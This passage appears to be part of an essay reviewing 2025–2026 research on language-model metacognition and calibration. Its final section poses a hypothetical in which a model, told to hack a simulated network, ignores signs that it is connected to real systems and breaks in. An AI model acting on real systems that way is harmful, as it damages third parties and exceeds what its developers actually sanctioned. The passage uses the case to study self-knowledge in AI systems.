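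Confidence shows a similar pattern. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six collections, then looked at cases where one model answered yes and another no. If the models had judged their own abilities, the one that answered yes should have done better on that question. Once the researchers allowed for overall differences in performance, it did better barely more often than chance. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes, much as people differ in their criterion for reporting a light. On mathematics, models trained to reason step by step did seem to know what they could solve, but only because they tried the problem before answering.

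Models contain more information than they report. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), researchers can estimate from a model's internal activity, before it produces any output, whether it will solve a mathematics or programming problem. This signal is specific to the model and differs from human judgments of difficulty. A human parallel is the patient whose brain registered the difficulty of the Stroop task but who could not report it.

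### Tests that avoid self-report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a difficult choice. In his Delegate Game, a model is shown a simulated teammate's results on 50 questions, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. Suppose a model gets 80% right on half the questions and 20% on the rest, while its teammate gets 60% on everything. The model would score 50% alone, but the team would score 70% if the model delegated exactly the questions it finds hard.

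Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions. He correlated each model's decision to answer a question with whether it had answered it correctly earlier, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many of the correlations were reliably above zero, but none exceeded 0.3. Where he could use the model's earlier uncertainty between the options instead of its accuracy, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for its team to score higher than either member alone, by 5 and 9 percentage points on two sets of questions.

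In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its answer was wrong, but it isn't shown that answer. To change its answer, it has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models succeeded in ways that guessing, picking an implausible option or adding random noise could not explain.

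When Ackerman (2026) presented the work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, he described the abilities as limited but real, and stronger in newer models. He said he could not completely rule out surface cues. The tests show that some information about a model's own state affects its choices even when no one asks the model to report on it. But the effect is weak, and models that did well at one game did not necessarily do well at the other.

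### Whether self-knowledge rises with capability

If self-knowledge reliably grew with capability, it would be harder to imagine a very capable reasoner without it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed evidence on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Some measures improve with model size. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. The larger model in each generation had a better (lower) Brier score than the smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing and rating every answer at 25%.

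Part of the Brier score depends only on how many answers are right, so a better score may reflect more knowledge. Gemini got 82.7% right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by only 0.040. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so varying their confidence improved the volunteer's score by 0.103. One volunteer is not a representative sample, but by this calculation the person's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's, though their Brier scores were almost the same.

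The M-ratio is the better measure for this purpose because it takes performance into account. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) estimated it for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, roughly the range of healthy people in perceptual experiments. When the task was to detect whether the word "the" had been removed from a sentence, GPT-5's d' was more than double that of the other two models, but its advantage in metacognitive efficiency, as measured by the M-ratio, was too uncertain to count as a meaningful difference.

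Researchers cannot use the M-ratio for every kind of question. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) applied it to open-ended factual questions in March 2026, but a later version withdrew those estimates. Such questions offer no choice between two alternatives from which to calculate d', so the method yields a ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli also found that his automatic marking had rejected many correct answers from models that wrote longer ones. With a different measure and corrected marks, accuracy did not predict how informative a model's confidence was. The study included only four models, all small, so it could have detected only a very strong relationship.

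In a larger comparison, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), Cacioli let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer, as Koriat and Goldsmith had done with people. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model withdrew wrong answers than right ones on 90 questions designed to test self-monitoring.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
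| GPT-5.4 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen | 30.1 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Gemma | 18.3 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

Monitoring improved with model size in one family, declined in another and hardly changed in the third. Across all the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first in monitoring but only ninth in accuracy. DeepSeek R1 was right on nearly every question but withdrew more than 90% of its answers. Each model took the test once, and an accurate model gives few wrong answers to withdraw, so the individual figures are rough. They are still hard to reconcile with a general law that self-monitoring improves with size.

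Calibration seems to depend heavily on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models available in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among the leaders in July, was off by only 0.1. But *AgentTime* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of large programming tasks, the same model gave scores in the mid-90s to some attempts that had earned less than 50%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that it rated almost all its answers at 90 or above in a question-answering test. Models from six developers gave 167 wrong answers in that test, 120 of them with a confidence of at least 80.

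Larger models may be better at predicting whether they will complete a task, but the evidence is mixed. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks. The large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. But Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would complete, with Claude models as an exception. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. The models' decisions about which tasks to take on were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor. Nelson and Leonesio's learners made the same kind of mistake when they stopped studying too early.

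Training can improve a model's calibration without making the model larger. According to *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time and 83.8% confident on average, while many other models were at least 99% confident but right only 56% to 72% of the time. After special training, Qwen3-8B, a small model, was right 81% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. Such training may not teach a model to spot its own mistakes. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer correctly. The predictions followed accuracy on questions like those in training, but on other subjects they mostly followed how consistently the model gave the same answer, so they would miss an error that the model makes every time. People who always apply the wrong rule for compound interest are confident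 for a similar reason.

### Skill with a false picture of the situation

An AI system could also be wrong about its circumstances while performing well. Suppose developers test a model's hacking ability by telling it to break into a simulated company network, but a configuration error has connected the model to the internet, so the systems it attacks are real. The model sees signs of this, gives them little weight and continues until it breaks in.

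In this imaginary case, the model can still act competently despite its false belief about where it is, like the typists who accepted the screen's version of their work. But the typists had little reason to doubt the screen, whereas the model has evidence against what the developers told it. The false belief also came from the developers, so the model might be quite able to represent its situation correctly.

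The example complicates the case for a self-unaware system. A model can cause this harm without scheming, and might avoid it if it understood its situation more accurately and then stopped. A system built to have no representation of itself or its effects could not work out that a supposed exercise was real. That matters little for an oracle whose answers people check before acting on them, but it would be a serious defect in an agent with internet access.
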